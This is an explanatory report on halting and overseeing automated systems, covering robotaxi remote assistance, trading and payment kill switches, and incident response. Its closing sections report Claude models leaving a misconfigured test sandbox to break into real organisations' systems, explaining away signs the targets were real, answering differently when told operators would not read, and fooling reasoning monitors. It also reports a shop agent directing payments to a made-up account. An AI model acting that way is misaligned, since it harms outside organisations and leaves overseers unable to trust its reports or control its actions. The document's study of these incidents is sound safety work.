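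Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company took "full responsibility for the communication gaps" at a city hearing in March. In its filing, however, Waymo said the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the CPUC's new rules to address. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) quotes the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, who disputed that the blackout was exceptional: "California loses power all the time." The safety engineer Philip Koopman said Waymo should hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials.

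The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Its staff can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there can cross intersections without sending a request. It has given the people who answer its emergency line more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

Letting the cars cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without first sending a request reduces the backlog of requests, but it also removes a check. Waymo therefore needs evidence that its cars can cross these junctions safely on their own, including when other drivers fail to stop. The change helps only in blackouts, but other events can also stop many cars at once.

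### How many people a fleet needs

The average number of remote staff busy at any moment is

vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × handling time in hours.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars and each request takes a person two minutes. One request per car every two hours would keep about 17 people busy (1,000 × 0.5 × 2/60), and one every ten minutes would keep 200 busy (1,000 × 6 × 2/60).

The monthly average barely reflects this problem. A month of ordinary demand needs an average of 16.7 people, and adding one three-hour blackout at the higher rate raises that to only 17.4.

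The company would need a few spare staff even on ordinary days, because requests sometimes bunch together by chance. If the cars' problems are independent, about 25 staff will usually be enough. In a blackout, the problems have a common cause, so the eight spare staff make little difference.

If each request takes two minutes, 25 staff can answer 750 an hour. Suppose each car drives for eight minutes after receiving help, then needs help again and cannot move without it. Within about half an hour, roughly 100 cars would be driving, 25 would be getting help and 875 would be waiting. Each car would wait about 70 minutes for help. In practice, many cars would resolve the problem themselves, as most of Waymo's did.

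In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. If 829 cars each sent a request every ten minutes and each request took two minutes, handling them would keep 166 people busy. But Waymo says a typical exchange lasts seconds, and at 20 seconds each, the same requests would keep only 28 people busy. The backlog suggests that requests came more often or took longer, or that too few of the staff on duty could handle them. Outsiders can't tell which, because all seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their cars receive help.

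Keeping 200 people on duty for a rare blackout would be expensive, so a company also needs to reduce demand quickly. It could stop accepting trips when the average wait passes one minute, and park cars before they reach the affected junctions. Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend its service after requests surged, and most cars in the hypothetical fleet would have been stuck long before then.

The order in which staff help the cars matters too. A car blocking an ambulance should come before one parked at the kerb, even if the parked car's request arrived first. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking one another. Staff might have to move one car before another could leave, which is difficult if the system handles each request separately.

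### California's rules for remote staff and stopped cars

The state had started to address these problems before the blackout. In 2024, after San Francisco's public safety officials complained, it passed a law on how driverless cars and emergency services should work together. The DMV put the details into its April 2026 rules, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to answer its emergency line within 30 seconds whenever its cars are on public roads. The person who answers must know the car's situation. An official standing beside a car must also be able to reach remote staff within 30 seconds through a voice device. Remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

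Emergency officials can keep a no-entry zone in place for as long as they need it. The two-minute deadline covers only the company's instruction to its cars. The cars may take longer to leave, and a car stuck in a blocked junction can't leave at all. The California DMV says that a company's permit may be restricted or suspended if its cars violate a zone.

Companies must train and certify their remote assistants and identify them to the DMV. Each assistant must have held a driving licence for at least three years and have a clean enough driving record. The licence can come from another country, so Waymo can keep using staff in the Philippines, who make up about half of its remote assistants. Markey's office objects that these staff have not passed a US driving test. The school-bus case makes that a reasonable concern, although Waymo says it trains them in local road rules.

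A company applying for a permit must also explain what its cars do when they lose contact with remote staff. The company needs a backup communications network, and after a system failure its cars must be able to make a controlled stop, away from moving traffic where practicable.

Companies now have to report immobilised vehicles. According to the California State Assembly, each report must include how long the car was stopped, any attempts to move it remotely, whether it blocked emergency workers or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's cars were immobilised at once. Recording simultaneous stops could reveal a common cause that separate reports would not show. Companies must also report hard braking, but only for cars with a testing permit, so those reports will not cover a commercial fleet.

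The DMV counts a car as immobilised only if it stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it. Most of the blackout stops would not qualify, because the car drove on by itself in over 96% of them. The CPUC separately counts stops of two minutes or more in which a car can't continue without outside help. Regulators need both measures, because a car could block an ambulance for 40 minutes and then drive away by itself without counting as immobilised.

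## Monitoring and halting AI that trades and pays

A trading program or purchasing agent is easy to cut off, because an exchange or payment service can refuse its next request. But it can do a lot of damage before anyone reads the first alarm, and its earlier orders may still be binding after it stops. Stock markets have dealt with this problem for decades, and their rules apply to automated trading whether or not the software uses AI. Many of the same checks would suit purchasing agents.

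### Checks before an order leaves the firm

The US market-access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), covers brokers, the firms that connect investors to an exchange. A broker must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates. The broker must keep these financial checks under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't supply the software that checks its own trades. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

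The EU's rules on algorithmic trading are more detailed (*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017), and the UK kept a version of them after leaving the EU.

| Control | EU rule for trading firms | Equivalent for a purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Block orders outside a set price range | Hold any purchase priced far from recent ones |
| Size | Cap the value and quantity of each order | Cap each payment and each quantity |
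| Repetition | Disable the system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person re-enables it | Suspend the agent after, say, 20 orders in an hour |
| Permission | Block trades in products the trader may not trade | Pay only approved accounts |
| Alerts | Alert staff within five seconds of the event | Alert the duty buyer |
| Reconciliation | Compare the firm's records with those of exchanges and brokers, in real time where they supply the data | Match payments with bank records, invoices and deliveries |

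Such checks protect a firm only if staff can't easily dismiss them. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The trader dismissed a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and Nordic share prices briefly plunged. Under the EU rules, a firm may override a block only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it.

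The crash led EU regulators to review these checks in 2024. ESMA, their coordinating body, drew on that review in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published in February 2026. National supervisors had been applying the rules differently, according to ESMA's announcement. The law firm Linklaters' summary of the briefing, *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, says that firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. A firm may find that hard with a language model, whose written explanation can differ from what drove its choice, but limits on price and size don't depend on any explanation.

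### How much an agent can spend before someone stops it

If nothing else stops a faulty agent, the most it can spend is

actions per minute × largest amount per action × minutes to halt.

If an AI agent makes five purchases a minute of up to $200 each, and the company takes 30 minutes to stop it, the agent can spend up to 5 × $200 × 30 = $30,000. The 30 minutes include the time to notice the problem, reach someone with the power to act, and make the halt take effect. Cutting the response to ten minutes would still leave $10,000 at risk.

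At that rate, an agent reaches a cumulative cap of $2,000 after two minutes, and the cap limits spending to that amount even if nobody responds until the next day. But if the cap reset automatically every hour, an agent that began malfunctioning on Friday evening could spend $120,000 over a 60-hour weekend. A person should therefore have to re-enable an agent that has reached its cap, as the EU rule on repeated executions requires.

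The cap also has to count orders when the agent places them. If suppliers charge on dispatch and the cap counts only completed payments, the agent could order $20,000 of goods before the first charge arrives. The EU rules require firms to count every order toward their limits as soon as they send it. A company with ten agents also needs a shared cap, because ten separate caps of $2,000 allow $20,000 in total spending.

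For trades, the formula gives the size of the position a program can build. The loss depends on how far prices then move, and it can exceed the original amount if the firm has borrowed to trade or has sold shares it doesn't own.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's loss from outdated code, mentioned earlier, shows the danger of setting limits without connecting them to controls that enforce them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the events.

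In late July 2012, Knight installed new code to prepare for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code ran on the servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. It reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function.

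A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Starting at about 8:01 am on 1 August, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Orders that reached the eighth server then switched on Power Peg, which kept sending smaller orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. From 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Knight lost more than $460 million.

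Senior staff saw positions building up in one account soon after the opening. That account had a $2 million limit, but reaching it did not stop any orders. Knight's monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted almost at once. An alert after five seconds would have come with positions at about $12 million, and someone would still have had to respond.

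Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on Power Peg there too. The SEC concluded that the staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the market-access rule, according to the SEC (2013).

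None of this involved AI, and a language model agent could fail less obviously, for example by buying plausible amounts of the wrong thing. But Knight could have caught its fault without understanding it. A program that compared the number of shares customers had ordered with the number its router was sending out would have found the mismatch immediately.

### What a halt has to do

The EU rules require a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) says this must work across every trading venue the firm uses. Cancelling orders is only one step in a halt, and the sequence of steps matters.

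1. Block new requests at the exchange connection or payment service. Otherwise the agent may notice that its orders have disappeared and place them again.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials, and those of any agents it has started. If the payment service checks only the signature and expiry time, a credential that a manager cancels at noon could keep working until midnight. The service therefore has to check a current list of revoked credentials.
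3. Cancel open orders, scheduled payments and subscriptions, and ask suppliers to confirm.
4. Compare the firm's records with those of the exchange, bank or suppliers, because some orders will have gone through while the halt was taking effect.
5. Decide what to do with whatever the agent has already bought or sold.

The last step, closing the unwanted positions, can be the most expensive. Knight still held its unwanted shares after the orders stopped, and sold them to Goldman Sachs at a discount. Selling everything quickly pushes prices down, but waiting leaves the firm exposed to further price changes.

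A halt can also create risk. Suppose an agent buys $10 million of shares and is about to sell $10 million of futures to offset losses if the shares fall. If it is halted between the two trades, the firm holds the shares without that protection, and a 3% fall costs it $300,000. The EU rules therefore require firms to be able to shut a system down without creating disorderly trading, and to have another way to manage its orders and positions. One option is a "reduce-only" mode, in which the system keeps running but can make only trades that shrink existing positions.

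### Proving that someone agreed to a payment

A trading firm chooses its own software and bears most of its own losses. But when an agent shops for a member of the public, the shopper, the agent's supplier, the shop and the bank may disagree about who should pay for a mistake. Sarah Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that people had mostly used shopping agents for recommendations and still made the payments themselves, but that companies were working to automate payment. She identified consent, disputes and liability as the main questions for regulators and industry standards.

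Several protocols are designed to record consent in a form that a bank can check. Google published its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. A shopper who is present signs the final basket and price, while one who will be absent signs the terms in advance, for example two concert tickets for at most £150 by Friday, and the agent may buy only within them. Another signed record shows the bank that an agent took part. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, uses a payment token that works only for one shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. In January 2026 Google and Shopify added the Universal Commerce Protocol, which covers a purchase from finding the product to after-sales support. Breeden warned that competing protocols could leave shoppers and merchants in "walled gardens".

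A signature doesn't prove that the shopper wanted what the agent bought, especially when purchases repeat. Someone who tells an agent to keep the fridge full has agreed to hundreds of future payments without seeing any of them. British law allows a customer to consent to a series of payments, but that consent means little without limits on the size of each payment, the weekly total, which shops the agent can use and how long the consent lasts.

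An agent may place the same order twice if the shop's reply gets lost and the agent assumes the first order failed. Payment services can prevent this by giving each intended purchase a number and treating two requests with the same number as one. An agent that starts the purchase over will get a new number, so the service should also hold a second order for the same goods placed soon after the first.

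Signed terms make some disputes easier to settle. The last column below is a suggested starting point, not current law.

| What went wrong | What the records show | Who should pay first |
|---|---|---|
| The agent spent more than the shopper allowed | A payment outside the signed terms | The payment company that accepted it |
| The shop sent the wrong item | A delivery that differs from the order | The shop |
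| A thief used the agent's key | A valid signature, perhaps with an unfamiliar address | The payment company, as with a stolen card |
| The agent bought the wrong thing within its terms | Nothing irregular | Unsettled |

Suppose a shopper in London asks an AI agent for a flight to Birmingham for under £700, and the agent books one to Birmingham, Alabama. The airline sold what the agent ordered, and the bank followed a valid instruction. The shopper could have been clearer, but only the agent's supplier can correct the problem for all users. Making suppliers pay for such mistakes would give them a reason to have agents confirm ambiguous orders, though suppliers would probably charge more or refuse open-ended instructions.

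Existing payment law was written for people and cards. US rules limit a customer's liability for unauthorised electronic payments. This limit generally doesn't cover payments by someone the customer gave a card or password to, unless the customer has told the bank that the person no longer has permission. It is unclear how far these rules apply to software, so a customer who stops using an agent should tell the bank as well as the agent's supplier. According to Breeden, the British Treasury plans to consult on how payment regulation should adapt to agents. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) shows that the committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, had already asked for more work on agents in payments and markets.

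### Agents that ran shops and bargained

Small trials with real money show the kinds of mistakes these rules will have to handle. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let staff talk it into discounts, and passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

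Newer models and better tools later made the shop mostly profitable. Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Because it ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, it was a poor check on the shopkeeper's generosity.

Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a version of the system in their newsroom in late 2025. They persuaded it to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. One of them produced fake board documents to suspend the manager's authority. A checkout rule against selling below cost would have prevented most of these losses, whatever the customers wrote.

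Bargaining agents can lose money without their owners noticing. In a trial that Anthropic described in April 2026, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with a $100 budget. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. A stronger model sold an item for about $2.70 more on average than a weaker one, and the people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. Spending caps can't detect such a steady loss. The owner would need to compare the agent's prices with an outside reference, such as recent sales of similar goods.

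These trials involved small sums, friendly or mischievous colleagues, and models that are now out of date, so they are poor evidence of how often today's agents fail. They are more useful for deciding where to put checks, because customers will keep trying to talk agents into bad deals.

### When every agent stays within its limits

A market can crash without any firm breaking a rule. Suppose 50 agents at different firms each hold $20 million of the same share, and each is allowed to sell its whole holding in a day. Ten agents are set to sell once the price has fallen 2%, and further groups of ten at 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. Each group's sale of $200 million pushes the price down another 2.5 percentage points.

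Bad news cuts the price by 2%. The first group sells, which increases the fall to 4.5% and triggers the second group. Its sale increases the fall to 7%, and the rest follow until the price is down 14.5%. If there were enough buyers to limit the effect of each group's sale to 1.5 points, the fall would stop at 3.5%. No single firm could tell from its own records which outcome was about to happen. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language models in finance, describes this kind of simultaneous selling as a plausible risk if many firms use similar models trained on similar financial data.

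Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested how similarly models behave. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and set aside the part of each response that corrected the gap between a share's price and its true value. What remained included reactions to trends and commentary. If N agents have remainders with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average remainder is

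(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as more agents join, because independent errors cancel out, but the second term does not shrink. In the experiment, the second term was about half the variance of a single model, so even an unlimited number of such agents would remove only about half of that variance.

More capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. Sharing a developer made no significant difference to the correlation, which suggests that buying from several developers may not give a market much diversity. But the result is based on only seven models, compared in 21 pairs.

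AI traders that act alike can make prices more accurate. When Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with language models in a simulated market for a single stock, prices followed the stock's true value more closely. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. This was a severe test, closer to coordinated deception than to ordinary news. The comments were unanimous and told the agents to trade on the lower value, and the market had no informed investor who could ignore them.

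However, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, cites experiments in which language models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. The survey found no study that measures herding among agents in live trading or records coordination between firms. It also describes a simulation in which a trading program learned to manipulate another trader through posts on a social feed, raising its own profit by about 50%. Similar agents could therefore sell together because someone has deliberately misled them all.

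### What the Bank of England is investigating

In her June speech, Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that if agents respond alike to the same triggers, they could amplify volatility in a crisis. She asked whether markets need guardrails, "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown.

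The Bank had already described its work on herding in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, which had accused it of waiting to see what happened. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected that criticism and wrote that the Bank was using simulations to find out when trading agents act alike, and might explore whether their goals should take account of public policy. The second idea would be difficult to put into practice, because an agent told to protect market stability might have to keep a falling share at its owner's expense, and the owner would then have a reason to remove the instruction.

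The main simulation is Project Logos, which the Bank runs with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* page describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. Under controlled conditions, researchers will compare the models' decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. They want to learn how the models interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to constraints, and what makes their choices more or less alike. A BIS poster also lists tests under stress and possible ways to change the agents' behaviour. BIS plans a proof of concept and a report, but the project page, last updated on 4 June 2026, lists the work as ongoing and gives no findings.

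The Bank's later statements focus on other dangers. The headline judgements in the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) treat advanced AI mainly as a source of cyberattacks and operational failures. Ingham (2026), in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, reports that in September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for rigorous testing before and after deployment, so that "intervention is both possible and effective". He thought that formal regulation might come later but was the wrong place to start. The headline of Popowicz (2026), *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, is stronger than the words Ingham quotes, which concern control of advanced models in general. Breeden raised the question of a market-wide switch for trading agents, but the Bank has not proposed one.

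### What circuit breakers can and can't do

A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move past a threshold. In the United States, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close pauses all share trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the day. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. Separate limits apply to individual shares. The handbook of the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, contains the UK version of the EU rules, which also requires trading venues to limit how many orders each member firm sends per second. Venues must be able to suspend a member and cancel its orders.

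A pause in trading can stop a chain of automatic selling. On 6 May 2010 an investment firm's program sold $4.1 billion of US share futures at a pace tied to trading volume, without regard to price. Other programs rapidly traded the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. Share indices fell by another 5–6% within minutes. A five-second pause in the futures market gave buyers time to return, and prices began to recover. The market-wide circuit breaker in force at the time didn't trigger because the fall didn't reach its threshold.

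In March 2020, US markets hit the 7% threshold for a trading pause on four days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the pauses had calmed the market without causing harm. Pauses in individual securities have a more mixed record. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses in shares and exchange-traded funds made it harder to value related funds.

Circuit breakers respond to prices, so they act only after a fall and can't identify its cause. They also pause everyone, including investors who want to buy. A fifteen-minute halt is long enough for a person to check whether a report is false, but an agent that reads the same false report again may resume selling. A halt on one exchange may also send sellers to one that is still open.

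### Should regulators be able to switch off AI traders?

A kill switch that applied only to AI traders could avoid some of these problems. If a fault made one widely used model start selling, regulators could halt every agent running it at once while everyone else kept trading. Each firm can already halt its own software, but it doesn't know what other firms' agents are doing and may be reluctant to stop before its competitors do.

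To halt AI trading, the regulator would have to know which orders came from AI. The EU's algorithm identifiers don't reveal the model behind an algorithm, and many cases are ambiguous. A person may place a trade that a language model recommended, or an AI agent may choose the strategy while an ordinary program sends the orders. If the halt covered only fully automatic trading, firms could avoid it by having someone click "approve".

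Stopping AI traders would also remove buyers. In the 50-agent example, the fall ended at 3.5% when each group's sale moved the price by 1.5 points, but reached 14.5% when each sale moved it by 2.5 points. If a halt stopped AI agents from buying while other investors were still selling, each sale could move the price more, turning the smaller fall into the larger one. A halt would also prevent firms from adjusting positions they had only partly protected.

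Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and closure for the day after 7%. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the authorities abandoned the system after four trading days. The two thresholds were so close that anyone still holding shares after the first pause had good reason to sell immediately. The American experience in 2020 suggests that wider gaps between thresholds reduce this danger, but agents could react to an approaching threshold much faster than people. A manipulator might even try to trigger the halt. Keeping the threshold secret would make that harder, but firms would be less able to plan for a halt.

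For now, these objections outweigh the case for a single switch, especially since nobody has measured herding among AI agents in live markets. A narrower power would be easier to justify. Regulators could require firms to record which model and version influenced each automated order, and to show in regular drills that they can stop any one model within seconds. If a model proved faulty, the regulator could order every firm using it to put it into reduce-only mode, with a limit on how fast it may sell. Other traders, including AI agents built on unaffected models, could keep buying. Researchers could also use the records to find out whether agents at different firms sell together.

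## Responding to an incident and reporting it

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, nearly causes it, or acts outside its operating limits. A safe stop or kill switch may end the immediate danger, but the operator still has to help the people affected, find out what happened, inform the authorities, and decide whether its other systems can keep running.

### From the first alarm to the rest of the fleet

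| Step | Who acts | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise | Whoever receives the alarm, complaint or phone call | Waiting for proof before calling it an incident |
| Contain | Duty operator with the power to stop the system | Looking for the fault while the system keeps running |
| Help those affected | Emergency services, remote staff, customer support | Helping customers but forgetting bystanders |
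| Preserve evidence | An engineer from outside the team that built the system | Restarting or updating the system before copying its records |
| Notify | One named person, with an engineer checking the facts | Giving a partial account and not correcting it |
| Investigate | A team that does not answer to the system's owner | Accepting the first plausible cause |
| Decide whether similar systems must stop | A senior manager who can suspend all of them | Waiting for the investigation to finish |

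The order of the response steps depends on the emergency. If a driverless taxi has hit someone, remote staff should keep the car still and call an ambulance before dealing with logs. If an AI purchasing agent is paying a criminal, the company should freeze the agent's account and then call the bank, which may be able to recover some of the money.

Evidence can disappear within hours. A car, for example, may record over its own video. After an incident involving the purchasing agent, an engineer should copy the logs, instructions, supplier messages and stock counts, and ask the developer of the model to keep that exact version available. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the incident's cause.

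On the first day, the manager needs to decide provisionally whether similar systems can keep operating. Suppose a fleet has driven a million miles on its current software when one car enters a closed lane. The fleet covers 100,000 miles a day, and the investigation will take two weeks. At the observed rate, the fleet would have 1.4 more such incidents in that time. With a single failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 4.7 per million miles, which would mean 6.6 more incidents. The manager may not have to stop every car, since keeping them all away from known roadworks until engineers find the cause would remove most of the danger.

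### Near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed it six weeks earlier after misreading the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

A near miss can reveal a hazard before it hurts anyone, and a lack of injuries is weak evidence that the hazard is minor. Waymo's recall documents list 11 closed-lane incidents without a collision. If one in 50 such incidents ended in a collision, the chance of seeing no collisions in 11 incidents would still be 80%.

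Staff are more likely to report near misses if the company lists in advance which events count. A taxi company could include every entry into a closed lane and every emergency stop that left less than a metre to spare. A manufacturer could include every payment that its payment service blocks because the account is not approved. The block stops the payment, but a fraudulent message may have prompted the agent's attempt and may also have reached the company's other agents.

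People also report more when they do not expect punishment. NASA, which cannot penalise pilots, has collected confidential reports of aviation incidents since 1976 and removes the names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports to NASA within ten days.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and then dragged her. Cruise said in a statement carried by TipRanks that the car mistook the frontal impact for a side collision, then pulled forward about 20 feet. The pedestrian suffered serious injuries.

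Cruise called the taxi's first impact unavoidable. The driving failure came afterward, when the taxi misjudged the collision and moved with a person in front of it. Engineers could address this failure by improving collision detection, as well as by keeping a car still after a collision.

The disclosure failure began the next day. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. According to Cruise, the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and examined more than 200,000 documents. It found that at meetings on 3 October, Cruise's staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but did not mention the dragging aloud. When connection problems made the video freeze and black out, they "remained silent", according to the review, as quoted by Gizmodo. Some employees already knew about the dragging but had not told the colleagues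 giving the briefing, who discovered it while watching the video with officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that the company kept sharing incomplete facts and video after the full facts emerged.

The California State Assembly refers to claims that Cruise paused the video before the dragging. Quinn Emanuel instead blamed the connection and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead officials at the meetings. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out at Stanford CIS that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that its report contains almost nothing about the two companies' interactions. On either account, Cruise had information that officials needed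 and did not make sure they received it.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise replaced its management, and Fortune (2024) reported inquiries by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Cruise made a settlement offer in January 2024, according to its filing with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024), and the case ended in a $112,500 penalty. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise had left the dragging out of its early crash reports. In November 2024 Cruise also admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. That admission concerned a written report, so it does not directly contradict Quinn Emanuel's finding about the meetings.

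Cruise's fines were small compared with the loss of its business. It never regained its permit to operate without a driver, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in late 2024. General Motors cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the crash may not have been the only reason. Pony.ai also lost its California permit after its 2021 crash, but it corrected the code immediately, NHTSA accepted the repair, and the DMV let it resume testing with a safety driver by late 2022. The comparison is imperfect because Pony.ai's crash injured nobody.

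Under a better procedure, one person would have collected what everyone in the company knew and written it down, starting with the worst fact and marking what remained uncertain. That person would have sent regulators the statement and the video as files, asked them to confirm that both arrived, and corrected the statement as soon as anyone learned more.

### Claude's intrusions during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company then stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and began searching its own records for similar cases the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It contacted its testing partner, Irregular, and the affected organisations on 27 July,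 and published an account on 30 July.

Each test asked a Claude model to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and the models entered real organisations' systems. In one case, four runs reached the same company and gained access to several hundred rows of its live data.

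In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first check that took little compute flagged 9.2 million of these for a Claude model to review, and the company found no other case as serious as the four.

Anthropic contained and disclosed the first three incidents within a week of starting its search, but took far too long to recognise them. The earliest of the three dated from April, and the fourth went unnoticed for about seven months. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

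It had also relied largely on one safeguard, the configuration of the test environment. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards because the tests were meant to measure what they could do without them. Anthropic later found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. A test that removes a product's safeguards therefore needs other protection, because a capable system can do real damage before anyone has approved it for use.

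Anthropic now uses a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, and to phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone leaves a connection open, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false. Testers should also check that each task can be solved, because a model given an impossible task may look for a solution outside the permitted area. In the fourth incident, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

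The same precautions apply to other systems. For example, a manufacturer should test its purchasing agent with a simulated payment service and no real credentials, and give the agent a way to report that it cannot fill an order.

### Why the model's explanation is weak evidence

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, with the models explaining away signs that their surroundings were real, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

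A model's stated reasons for an action may not be its actual reasons, so Anthropic tested the explanations given by Claude Mythos 5, the model whose behaviour worried the company most.

- Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated incoming evidence as real after only 1% of its actions.
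- They interrupted the record of the incident and asked whether the model's actions might cause real harm. It acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, but 27% when they described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read.
- They replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it said that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of them, much as before.

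The third result is the most useful to an investigator because the model's stated belief changed but its behaviour did not. The model kept to its original route unless it was told unambiguously that the target was on the public internet. Edited replays cannot reproduce an incident exactly, and other models graded many of the answers. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

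A reassuring explanation can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran new monitors, which read the models' reasoning, on the incident records. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated.

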